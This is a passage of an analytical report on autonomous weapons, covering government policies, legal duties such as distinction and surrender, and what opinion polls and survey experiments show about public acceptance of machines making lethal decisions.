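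The British Ministry of Defence's policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be limits that someone sets before launch, so Britain does not require a person to approve every strike. The government says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. A House of Lords committee complained in 2023 that the government had not adopted a working definition of such weapons, which makes the promise difficult to check.

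China seems to favour a narrow ban. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve by learning in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, as most readers of the paper assume, then any weapon that can be switched off is acceptable.

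Russia argues that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. Its diplomats accept that control matters but reject "meaningful human control" as a common standard. That position would leave Russia free to judge that a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia was under adequate control because operators had chosen the petrol station.

The four governments all say publicly that people must remain responsible. None of them has to prove to anyone else that people do, so their statements are better evidence of which commitments they want to avoid than of how their forces fight.

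### Military reasons for keeping people involved

A commander answers for what her unit does, so she has a personal interest in controlling its weapons. After the 2009 firefight in which his platoon shot two of its own men, Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. International criminal law also holds commanders responsible if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing war crimes and did not take reasonable steps to stop them.

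This form of responsibility is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it assumes a subordinate who commits a crime, and software cannot commit one. If a weapon attacks civilians because of a fault that nobody foresaw, there may be nobody to convict. Horowitz replies that the commander who authorised the weapon is always accountable. An army could dismiss the commander on that basis, but a criminal court would usually need proof that she intended the harm or knowingly took the risk.

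Another reason is rules of engagement, which are orders about when and against whom troops may use force. They are often stricter than the law, and they can change overnight, for instance when a ceasefire begins. A sentry can obey a new order as soon as he hears it, but a drone searching without a radio link will continue under the old one.

Commanders also need weapons to be predictable, because other units plan around them. If a drone may attack any truck on a ten-kilometre stretch of road, friendly drivers cannot safely use that stretch until the drone has gone. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against anyone or anything that commanders did not mean to attack, so the term covers an attack on a friendly aircraft as well as one on a school bus. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were unintended engagements by this definition.

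These reasons would matter even to a government that ignored the laws of war. They apply less where there are few friendly forces or bystanders, and Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier autonomy is to justify. Ramos agrees about high altitude and the open ocean but opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat.

### Legal reasons

The laws of war place three main duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets them out most fully. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts that customary law imposes the same basic duties.

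- Distinction: they may direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Civilians are protected unless and for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a lawful one.

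Recognition software can help with distinction by distinguishing a tank from a tractor. Proportionality is much harder to automate, because the value of a target depends on the commander's plans. Destroying a truck that is carrying shells for an assault in an hour may justify a risk to bystanders that destroying the same truck once it was empty would not. The commander can make this judgment before launch and set limits to match, but the judgment becomes outdated if a crowd gathers or the assault is called off.

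The duty to cancel allows some weapons that cannot be recalled, such as artillery shells. But combined with the duty to choose methods carefully, it means that an army with two equally effective drones, only one of which an operator can call off, would need a good reason to send the other one towards a town.

### The Red Cross proposal and the replies to it

The ICRC holds that these duties belong to people, who cannot hand them over to a machine. Since 2021 it has called for new treaty rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit their targets, how long and where they operate, and their use near civilians, and would require people to supervise them. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law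 blog on 3 December, renews the call to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

The ICRC supports that ban partly on legal grounds, because a person's status can change in seconds when he is wounded or surrenders. It also objects on ethical grounds to reducing a human being to sensor data and killing him when the data match a profile, and this objection would remain even if the machine never made a mistake.

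Other lawyers hold that the law governs effects. Schmitt and Thurnher argued in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that the law prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a lawful target, and that autonomy alone does not put a weapon in this category. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually obey the law better than soldiers, because they do not shoot out of fear or revenge. On this view, a weapon should be judged by how often it harms people it should have spared. Horowitz would similarly approve any weapon that passes its tests and legal review, but he concedes that weapons meant to attack individual people would be among the hardest to approve, especially if they had to judge who was a combatant.

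Despite their opposing slogans, both sides accept guns that shoot down missiles automatically, and both expect a person to make legal judgments before launch. They disagree about whether those judgments are enough when the target is a human being. The ICRC believes existing law already restricts such weapons, but its call for new rules suggests that the law does not clearly prohibit them.

### A soldier who surrenders

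Suppose a drone is searching a trench for enemy infantry when a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands. The law forbids attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. This rule binds the attacker if he recognises the surrender or, in the circumstances, should have recognised it.

An operator with a working video link can often recognise a surrender. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers surrendered to an unarmed drone from an American battleship, whose crew were watching through its camera. Software could learn common signals such as raised hands or a white cloth. It would have more trouble with a man whose arms are broken, or with one who crawls towards the drone to beg. Ramos gives a similar example of a child crouching beside a road, who might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

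A lawyer who judges weapons by their effects would compare how often software and people recognise a surrender. If, hypothetically, 100 soldiers tried to surrender, and software recognised 95 of them while tired operators recognised 85, using the software would save ten lives. The ICRC could still object that no person had judged the five soldiers the software killed. There seems to be no public test that measures either recognition rate. Until someone produces a good one, the claim that a machine could comply with the law is a prediction, and the poor results of detectors in unfamiliar conditions are a reason to doubt it.

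People also fail this test. According to American military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, a helicopter crew in Iraq reported in 2007 that two men wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that the men could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. The crew had understood that the men wanted to surrender, so better recognition would not have helped. Software with a firm rule against shooting people with raised hands might have spared the men.

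The comparison with artillery gives the effects-based side only limited support. A shell cannot detect a surrender either, but the drone's camera is pointed at the man in the trench, whom a gunner cannot see. If the test is whether the attacker should have recognised the surrender, an army should not be able to avoid that test by sending a drone whose camera feed nobody watches.

A ban on targeting people would not settle every such case, because a tank's crew may climb out with their hands up while a drone is homing in on the tank, which remains a lawful target. A human in the loop cannot protect them either if she approves the strike before they surrender and a jammed link then prevents her from stopping it. To protect surrendering soldiers, someone must be able to see them and still stop the attack.

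### How armies enforce the rules

Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts these legal reviews under its own policy. Government lawyers do this work, mostly in secret, and many countries have no regular procedure for it. Reviews are also better suited to a rifle, which stays the same for decades, than to a drone whose developers update its software every few weeks.

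Testing is supposed to close this gap. The directive requires testers to check that a weapon's critical safety features still work after its software changes. It also requires monitoring for changes on the battlefield that call for new tests. Much of the oversight falls to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that office's staff by about half, while the requirements stayed the same.

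After an attack, investigators need records. The directive requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit, but it does not specify what a weapon must record during a strike.

When people carry out every step of an attack, investigators can learn much about what went wrong. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building that the Taliban had seized, and killed 42 people. Investigators interviewed those involved, studied the aircraft's recordings, and traced the error to faulty equipment, poor communication and individuals' decisions. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that the attack was unintentional. Many critics found this far too lenient. If an autonomous drone had carried out the attack, investigators might have had no crew to interview and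 no recordings to study.

### Rules and practice

A written rule is good evidence of what an institution wants to be responsible for and who has to sign, but much weaker evidence of what happens in a command post. An operator can comply with a rule that requires her approval without examining any of the targets. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that time pressure and automation bias turn supervision into rubber-stamping, and the laboratory experiments give some reason to believe this.

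Little is publicly known even about the senior review. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Developers may have been avoiding autonomous weapons or designing theirs to fit the exemptions. By August 2023, an official had said the process had started but the details were classified, so it is unclear whether anyone has ever rejected a weapon.

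Practice can also be stricter than the rule. Horowitz reports that many people in the Pentagon believed the directive prohibited autonomous weapons, and he thinks this belief held back development of the weapons. If he is right, a misreading has kept people in the loop where the directive did not require them, and correcting it could reduce human control without any change to the text.

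## Opinion polls: how support changes with the degree of human control

Polls suggest that most Americans would require a person to approve each strike, which the American directive does not do. People in other countries also become less supportive as machines take over more of an attack. Levels of support and opposition depend heavily on how the question is worded. Pollsters have rarely asked about the weapons armies now use most, in which a person picks the target and software steers the weapon over the last stretch.

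### Six uses of AI in nine countries

The most detailed survey so far is the work of Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*. Between 28 January and 2 March 2026, the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 adult internet users for them, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses were not lethal: finding supply routes on satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were lethal, and the researchers intended each to leave less of the decision to people:

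- Decision support: "AI is used to identify potential targets for future air strikes."
- Human in the loop: while a battle is under way, AI uses live data to suggest ways to attack.
- Fully autonomous: a defence system run by AI finds enemy units on the battlefield and destroys them "without human intervention."

The last column of the table gives the same people's average agreement, also on a scale from 1 to 7, with the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

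| Country | Identifies targets | Suggests attacks | Destroys units by itself | "Never without human control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
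| China | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Respondents in every country rated the autonomous system lowest of all the uses, lethal and non-lethal. Averaged over the nine countries, ratings of the lethal uses fell from 5.05 to 4.92 and then to 4.51. The

 second drop, which came with removing the person, was about three times as large as the first.

Even so, the autonomous system scored above the midpoint of the scale everywhere except Britain. The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4. The error matters only for the British score of 3.89, which would count as mild acceptance if the midpoint were 3.5.

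The three lethal items differ in more than automation. One concerns future air strikes and another concerns a battle already under way. Some people may have rated the battle item lower because it leaves less time to think. The autonomous item describes a defence system, which probably sounds more acceptable than a drone sent to find and attack targets. Jungherr and colleagues expect that people with principled objections would have reacted more strongly to an offensive weapon.

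The "human in the loop" item also doesn't mention anyone approving a strike. It describes software that suggests attacks, which is decision support, just like software that identifies targets. The survey therefore has no item for a weapon that waits for a person's approval and then strikes, which is how a drone with terminal guidance normally works. It measures how people feel about advisory software and about a weapon that acts alone, but not about most of the systems in between.

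The last two columns of the table are hard to reconcile. Americans agreed strongly (6.05) that machines should never decide on life and death without human control, yet on average found it slightly appropriate for a machine to destroy enemy units without human intervention (4.31). Some may have taken "enemy units" to mean missiles or empty vehicles. Others may have thought that a commander who switches the system on is controlling it, which is roughly the American government's position. People also find it easier to agree with a principle than to apply it to a weapon that might protect their own side.

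### People who gave no answer

Many respondents said they could not assess these uses of AI, from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. Of the 9,000 people surveyed, 1,097 rated none of the six uses. Older people, women and people with less education were more likely to be in this group. So were people with strong principled objections to autonomous weapons, which means the averages in the table probably overstate acceptance.

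The country averages include only people who answered, which could change the results meaningfully. In the United States, 779 of 1,000 people rated the autonomous system, giving it an average of 4.31. If the other 221 had given it an average of 3, the American score would have been 4.02, almost exactly the middle of the scale. The researchers did fill in missing answers statistically when they analysed what predicts support.

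### What predicts support

The best predictor of support was a favourable view of AI in general. Jungherr and colleagues adjusted for people's other attitudes, age, gender and education, and found that each extra point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six military uses. Each extra point of hawkishness, or willingness to use military force, was associated with 0.17 points more. Principled opposition to autonomous weapons made almost no difference (−0.01).

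That last result comes largely from averaging the six uses. Someone who thinks machines should never kill has no particular reason to object to software that finds evacuation routes. Principled opposition did reduce support for the autonomous system when it was analysed alone. The table shows how many points the rating changed when an attitude was one standard deviation stronger, so that attitudes measured on different scales can be compared.

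| Attitude | All six uses | Autonomous lethal system only |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| Hawkishness | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| AI is risky for society | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Principled opposition to autonomous weapons | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Even for the autonomous system, people's views of AI's benefits mattered about four times as much as principled opposition did. This is a problem for campaigners who assume that a widely shared moral objection to "killer robots" will turn people against military AI in general.

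The researchers had predicted that people who saw AI as risky would be less supportive, but found the opposite. They suggest that some people consider AI dangerous and therefore want their own side to have it. A simpler explanation is that some respondents choose high numbers whatever the question. This would make most attitudes look positively related to support and could hide part of a real negative effect of principled opposition.

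These are also correlations from a single survey, so they don't show that liking AI causes people to accept its military uses. If it does, American support for those uses may soon fall. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% eleven months earlier.

Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, and differences in attitudes, such as optimism about AI, explained nearly half of that. Support was still linked to some local concerns. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more supportive of military AI.

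### American polls in early 2026

According to *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), 79% of respondents in an online poll of 1,976 adults said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The figure was 81% among both Democrats and Republicans. ITIF, a Washington think tank, paid for the poll, which the American polling company Morning Consult ran on 25 February, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models.

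In the same poll, 75% said that AI was not yet reliable enough to make life-or-death decisions in war without human oversight. The word "yet" implies that better technology might change their minds. But because the statement combines reliability with oversight, we can't tell how many respondents were worried about the machine's errors and how many would want a human to decide however well the machine performed.

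Quinnipiac University asked Americans whose reading of a medical scan they would rely on if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone, while 81% wanted both and 14% wanted only the human. Most people seem to want a human involved even when the AI is more accurate, although some may have assumed that the two together would be more accurate than either alone.

Concern about autonomous weapons was high, but about as high as concern about other AI risks. In the February poll, described in Morning Consult's memo *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), 54% were "very concerned" about AI weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement. The same share were very concerned about secret monitoring of people's online activity, and 56% about misinformation. This fits the nine-country finding that people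 judge military AI partly as they judge AI in general.

The second poll surveyed 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March, a week after the war with Iran began. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for limits on military AI, sponsored it. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) prints the exact questions, which makes it more useful than the first poll.

In that poll, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment, not be left entirely to artificial intelligence systems". That statement is hard to disagree with, and the American directive already requires human judgment. Respondents also considered a much stricter rule, under which an operator must approve the use of lethal force before an AI-powered system can take a life. 73% supported it, 13% opposed it and 15% were unsure. Most of the public seems to want more human control than the directive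 requires.

People were more evenly divided on whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide by themselves to take a human life in war, with 57% saying no and 29% saying yes. More than twice as many people would permit such weapons as openly oppose a rule that would prevent them from acting alone. The word "ever" may explain part of the gap, because someone can support a general rule and still imagine an emergency that justifies breaking it. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a question proposes.

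Sponsors can choose which of these figures to publicise. ARI's press release, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026), gives the 75% near the top and omits the 29%.

None of these questions covered how carefully the human must check each target. People who want an operator to approve each strike presumably picture someone who can see the target and refuse. They might feel differently about an operator who spends a few seconds on each target in a long list.

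### How wording changes the answer

Pollsters have found anything from 21% to 53% of Americans in favour of AI or autonomous weapons within about six months.

| Poll | What people judged | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | The US developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Gallup, 2025 | The same, if other countries develop them first | 53% | 32% |
| ITIF, February 2026 | Developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons | 21% | 62% (49% would allow research only, 13% not even that) |
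| ARI, March 2026 | Letting AI weapons decide alone to take a life | 29% | 57% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | The military using AI to select targets | 36% | 51% |

Vigers and Lall report the Gallup results in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. Gallup conducted the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit organisation. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reported it in September 2025. Mentioning foreign competition raised support by 14 percentage points. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Michael Horowitz have long disagreed about whether such shifts mean that opposition is shallow, a question that survey experiments are better suited to answer.

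Support also depends on whether the question is about developing a weapon or deploying it, which is a greater commitment. In ITIF's poll, 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop AI-controlled weapons even if it chose not to deploy them. Both a government defending its research programme and a campaigner opposing deployment could therefore cite the poll.

Small changes in how a question describes the machine's role may matter as much. Americans in the nine-country survey gave an average of 4.85 out of 7 to AI that would "identify potential targets", but 51% in Quinnipiac University's poll opposed AI that would "select" them. On a similar question in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, reported in *Most Americans Fear AI*, 48% said that the government should never use AI to determine the target of a strike. "Identify potential targets" implies that somebody will choose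 among them later, while "select" and "determine" sound like the final choice. In practice the same software might do both jobs, depending on how closely officers check its list.

The samples also differed. Quinnipiac's interviewers telephoned 1,397 randomly selected adults, whereas Ipsos recruited the nine-country sample from people who had signed up to take online surveys. People who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than those who answer a phone call, and comfort with AI predicts support.

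A University of Maryland survey in February 2024 included the question that comes closest to describing a partially autonomous weapon. Respondents considered an international treaty that would let a weapon's AI find and lock on to a target but leave the decision to fire to a person. According to Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, 81% wanted the United States to work towards such a treaty, including 77% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats.

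This is good evidence that Americans accept the division of labour in a drone with terminal guidance, but it doesn't show that they prefer it, because respondents weren't offered a treaty that also banned AI from finding targets. Some may have supported the proposal because it included inspections by a UN agency or because it was compared to treaties on nuclear and biochemical weapons. Still, respondents first read an explanation of why militaries want autonomous weapons, so their answers were better informed than those in most polls.

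Fewer people accept AI in decisions outside the military, even as an assistant. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final call, and 26% would let it assist with parole. Even fewer would let it decide alone, so leaving the final decision to a human makes AI more acceptable, though not necessarily popular.

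### The earlier international polls

Before 2022, most international polling on autonomous weapons came from campaigners for a ban. In December 2018, Ipsos polled people in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated. The question described weapons capable of "independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention" and contrasted them with existing drones, for which humans do both. Human Rights Watch reported that 61% were opposed, 22% were not and 17% were unsure. Opposition was 78% in Turkey, 72% in Germany, 60% in China, 54% in Britain and 52% in the United States.

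Two-thirds of the opponents said that allowing machines to kill would cross a moral line, and 54% said that the weapons would be unaccountable, objections that better recognition software would not resolve.

A nearly identical poll in January 2017 had found 56% opposed, and the campaign's coordinator concluded from the rise that public sentiment was "hardening". The three countries added in 2018 don't explain the rise, because opposition in them also averaged 61%. But Ipsos had slightly revised the question, and some countries' changes are implausibly large for two years, such as a 24-point rise in China. An Ipsos poll of 28 countries published in 2021 again found 61% opposed, so any hardening seems to have stopped.

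A 2019 YouGov poll of ten European countries, also commissioned by campaigners, asked about policy instead, and 73% of respondents wanted their government to work towards a treaty banning autonomous weapons. That is higher than the opposition to the weapons in most Ipsos polls, perhaps because a treaty would also bind other countries. An American who accepts autonomous weapons only because China might build them could still support a ban that applied to both countries.

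The relationship between age and opposition has reversed since 2018. That year, opposition increased with age and was highest, at 68%, among people aged 50 to 64. In the surveys of 2025 and 2026, older people were more accepting. Quinnipiac University found that 69% of the youngest adults opposed AI selecting targets, while the oldest group supported it by 47% to 32%. The nine-country survey found a weaker tendency in the same direction. The surveys asked different questions in different countries, so opinions may not have actually changed, but the newer results make it unwise to assume that opposition will fade as a generation used to AI grows older.

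### Majority opposition and qualified acceptance

The 2018 Ipsos poll found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, while the 2026 nine-country survey found that Americans on average considered one slightly appropriate. Some of the difference may be a real change in opinion after years of news about drones in Ukraine. But both results could be true at the same time, because an average does not show how many people are on each side.

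The American public was divided over the autonomous system, and describing it as mildly in favour would be misleading. The average rating was 4.31, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers are spread, was 1.97. It would be about 2 if all seven answers were equally popular. Similar figures are possible even when most people are opposed. Suppose that, of 100 people, 26 choose 2, another 26 choose 3, 34 choose 6 and 14 choose 7. A majority of 52 find the system inappropriate, yet the average is 4.32, with a standard deviation of 1.95, because the supporters' ratings are further from the middle than the opponents' are.

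The surveys also framed the issue differently. The 2018 question described weapons that choose their own targets in war, and included statements that the United Nations was reviewing the moral implications and that humans control today's drones. The 2026 item described a defence system destroying enemy units, and came immediately after five less alarming uses of AI. Someone could sincerely oppose the first and accept the second. Ships' guns that shoot down missiles fit the second description reasonably well, and even the ICRC does not want to ban them.

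In both kinds of survey, people prefer that a human makes the lethal decision in every comparison that varies who makes it. But the two kinds produce different estimates of how many people would refuse a weapon that makes this decision without a human, which is the figure that campaigners and governments most often quote.

### Israel, Taiwan and Ukraine

People who live with a military threat might judge these weapons differently, but there is little evidence about their views. In the 2018 poll, support was highest in India (50%) and Israel (41%) (Ipsos, 2019). Human Rights Watch reports that 41% of Israelis opposed the weapons, so Israelis were apparently split evenly. The poll took place five years before the war in Gaza, and the nine-country survey did not include Israel. The more recent experiment with Israeli military personnel tested their trust in targeting software, not whether civilians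 accept it.

Taiwan gave the autonomous system its highest rating, and removing the person reduced support less there than anywhere else. Finland gave one of the lowest ratings. Optimism about AI explains this difference better than danger does, although two countries are too few to settle the matter. Taiwan faces a possible Chinese invasion, but Finland also has a long border with Russia. Taiwanese respondents were more optimistic about AI, rating its benefits to society at 5.00 out of 7, compared with 4.11 in Finland.

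The most important gap in the polling is Ukraine. Neither the 2018 poll nor the nine-country survey covered it, and there seems to be no published national poll of Ukrainians on how much of an attack a machine should control. Ukrainians could favour more machine control because they depend on these weapons for their defence and ground robots could replace their sons and daughters in assaults. They could also favour less, because people in Zaporizhzhia live within range of Russian drones that nobody can call back.

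## Survey experiments: what raises and lowers acceptance

Polls show that people prefer a human to make the lethal decision, but they rarely show how much of this preference comes from fear of the machine's errors and how much from a belief that machines should never kill.

A survey experiment can help separate these motives. Researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions of a weapon, then compare the groups' answers. Random assignment should make the groups similar in age, politics and attitudes to AI, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from the description.

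However, people fill in whatever a description leaves out. If one group reads about a drone with a pilot and another about a drone without one, the second group may assume its drone makes more mistakes. The answers would then partly reflect beliefs about accuracy, even though the researchers varied only human control. To separate the effect of human control from that of these beliefs, researchers have to state how accurate each drone is, and few experiments have done so.

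### The dispute between Carpenter and Horowitz

In 2013, Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through YouGov and published the results on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations. She found that 55% opposed autonomous weapons, 26% supported them and 18% were unsure. When she asked respondents to explain their answers, supporters most often mentioned protecting American troops, and she noted in Good Authority that they rarely gave humanitarian reasons.

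The result mattered to a legal argument from Human Rights Watch, which had claimed that autonomous weapons might violate the Martens Clause. This provision in the laws of war refers to the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty settles a question. If most people found the weapons abhorrent, campaigners could argue that existing law already gave grounds for opposing them.

In a 2015 experiment, Horowitz tested how firmly Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Among those who read no scenario, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, support was 61% when the weapons protected American troops and worked better than the alternatives, and 41% when they were for attack and worked no better. Horowitz concluded in his 2016 article that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the public conscience.

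Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that Horowitz had measured something else, because his scenarios presented possible advantages of the weapons as facts and left out drawbacks that had worried her respondents, such as malfunctions and civilian deaths. She compared the scenarios to asking people about torture after telling them that a bomb is about to explode and that torture works. More people may then approve of torture, but their answers are a poor guide to their conscience.

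Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience directly, only to test whether context changes opinions. He conceded that none of his scenarios made autonomous weapons worse than the alternatives. He said Carpenter had already shown that most people opposed the weapons, so he wanted to know whether anything would reduce that opposition. He added that many people have barely thought about the subject, and that someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too.

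Carpenter was right that the scenarios were one-sided. Even the least favourable one produced slightly more support than no scenario, so the experiment shows only how far support can rise. Horowitz was right that this is enough to show that opinions depend on context. But it is weak evidence about the Martens Clause, since people can support a weapon that protects their own soldiers and still have moral doubts about it.

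Carpenter's preference for questions without a scenario is harder to defend, because they measure people's guesses about the weapon as well as their values. One of her unsure respondents feared "too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life." The fear of error is partly a prediction about how well the weapon would work, and better information could change it.

### A remote-controlled or an autonomous drone

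Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) then tested the effect of error directly in *Algorithmic Aversion?*. They asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-approved operation against Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in Nigeria, in which a commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village. The commander can use a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot chooses the target, or an autonomous one, whose software chooses it. Both keep UN troops out of danger, but either could mistake civilians for insurgents.

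The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups. One read nothing about how likely each drone was to mistakenly hit civilians. Two groups read that the risk was the same for both drones, and one of these also read that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. The fourth group read that the remote-controlled drone was somewhat more likely to hit civilians, and the fifth read that it was much more likely to. Everyone then had to choose one of the drones.

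The study reports most of its results as odds ratios. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who don't. In the group that read nothing about risk, 7% preferred the autonomous drone, so the odds were 7/93, or about 0.075. Stating that the risk was equal multiplied the odds by 2.01, to about 0.15, which corresponds to 13%. Making the remote-controlled drone somewhat riskier multiplied them by another 10.24. Going from somewhat to much riskier multiplied them by only 1.24, a change that was not statistically significant. The last three percentages in the table are estimates from these ratios.

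| What people read about the risk to civilians | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| The same for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 66% |

The second row is some of the best evidence on whether people value human control for its own sake. Even when both drones were equally likely to hit civilians, about 87% preferred the one with a pilot. But participants had to choose one even if they had no preference, and a slight preference for the pilot counted the same as a strong one.

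The third row suggests that many participants cared only slightly about having a human pilot. Roughly half seem to have preferred a pilot when the risks were equal but not when he was somewhat more likely to kill civilians. About a third preferred the pilot even when he was much more dangerous. Some of them may object on principle to machines killing people, and others may not have believed the figures.

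In a separate survey, 300 Americans who were not told the risk of hitting the wrong target estimated it, on average, at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. This supports Horowitz's side of the dispute, because it means that people who are asked without context already assume the autonomous drone is more likely to hit the wrong target. Yet respondents who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the remote-controlled drone, so the assumption does not explain all of the opposition.

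Carpenter's criticism of one-sided scenarios also applies to this experiment, since no group read that the autonomous drone was the more dangerous one, though support started at 7% and so had little room to fall.

### Responsibility and dignity

Promising that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not significantly increase support for the autonomous drone. In another survey by the same researchers, of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought legal accountability would be harder to establish for an autonomous drone, and 55% said the same of moral responsibility. But people who thought so were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone.

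This is weak evidence that responsibility doesn't matter. The two groups compared had about 195 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase of five percentage points. The promise may also have been too vague to reassure anyone, because participants did not learn what would happen to the officers. Still, few people mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice, while many mentioned mistakes.

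A month later, the researchers asked 836 of the original participants about dignity: whether even terrorists deserve it, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an execution machine that makes its own decisions would violate a prisoner's dignity. People who scored higher on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. The link was statistically significant but was weaker when the pilot was more likely to hit civilians.

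Part of the link is built into the measure, since someone who thinks that only humans should kill humans has nearly answered the question about the drones. In the larger survey, which is more informative, 71% saw no difference in how far the drones respected human dignity, although 41% thought that being killed by a computer program was less ethical than being killed by a pilot. One participant wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". The moral objection therefore seems real, but few people express it in the language of dignity that the ICRC and campaigners use.

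### Other countries and other enemies

The Prague researchers and Anja Dahlmann tested whether Americans accept autonomous weapons more readily when the targets are terrorists. *Mind over Metal* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, 2026) reports their preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

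According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Peace Research Center Prague's summary of the study, information about risk affected opinion similarly in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese participants were more supportive overall, which fits China's high ratings in the nine-country survey. The summary gives only the direction of these effects, so it does not show whether people in the other countries reacted as strongly as Americans had in 2022. Still, the findings make it less likely that the earlier result was limited to Americans or to terrorist enemies.

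*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports a contrasting result from Japan, where Arai and Matsumoto surveyed people online and found no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones. Participants cared more about avoiding civilian casualties than military ones. The review's interpretation is that human oversight may matter less to the public than researchers had thought. That may be true in Japan, but the lack of a significant preference in one survey doesn't show that there is none, and it is hard to weigh this result against the 87% of Americans who wanted a pilot when the risks were equal.

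### Moral objections that depend on facts

In two surveys of Americans, reported in *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found that moral conviction was common, that opponents differed in their reasoning, and that some views depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. They classified people by whether they held their view as a moral conviction and whether they were concerned about the weapon itself or about what it does. They argue that it is too simple to divide opposition into a practical majority and a moral minority, as the Prague experiments might suggest.

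In a 2020 draft, Horowitz and Maxey name four types of reaction. The table below shows roughly how these fit the two features, and its last column gives examples of what might change the minds of people with each reaction.

| Reaction | Moral conviction | Main concern | What might change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral instinct | Yes | The weapon itself | A person making the lethal decision |
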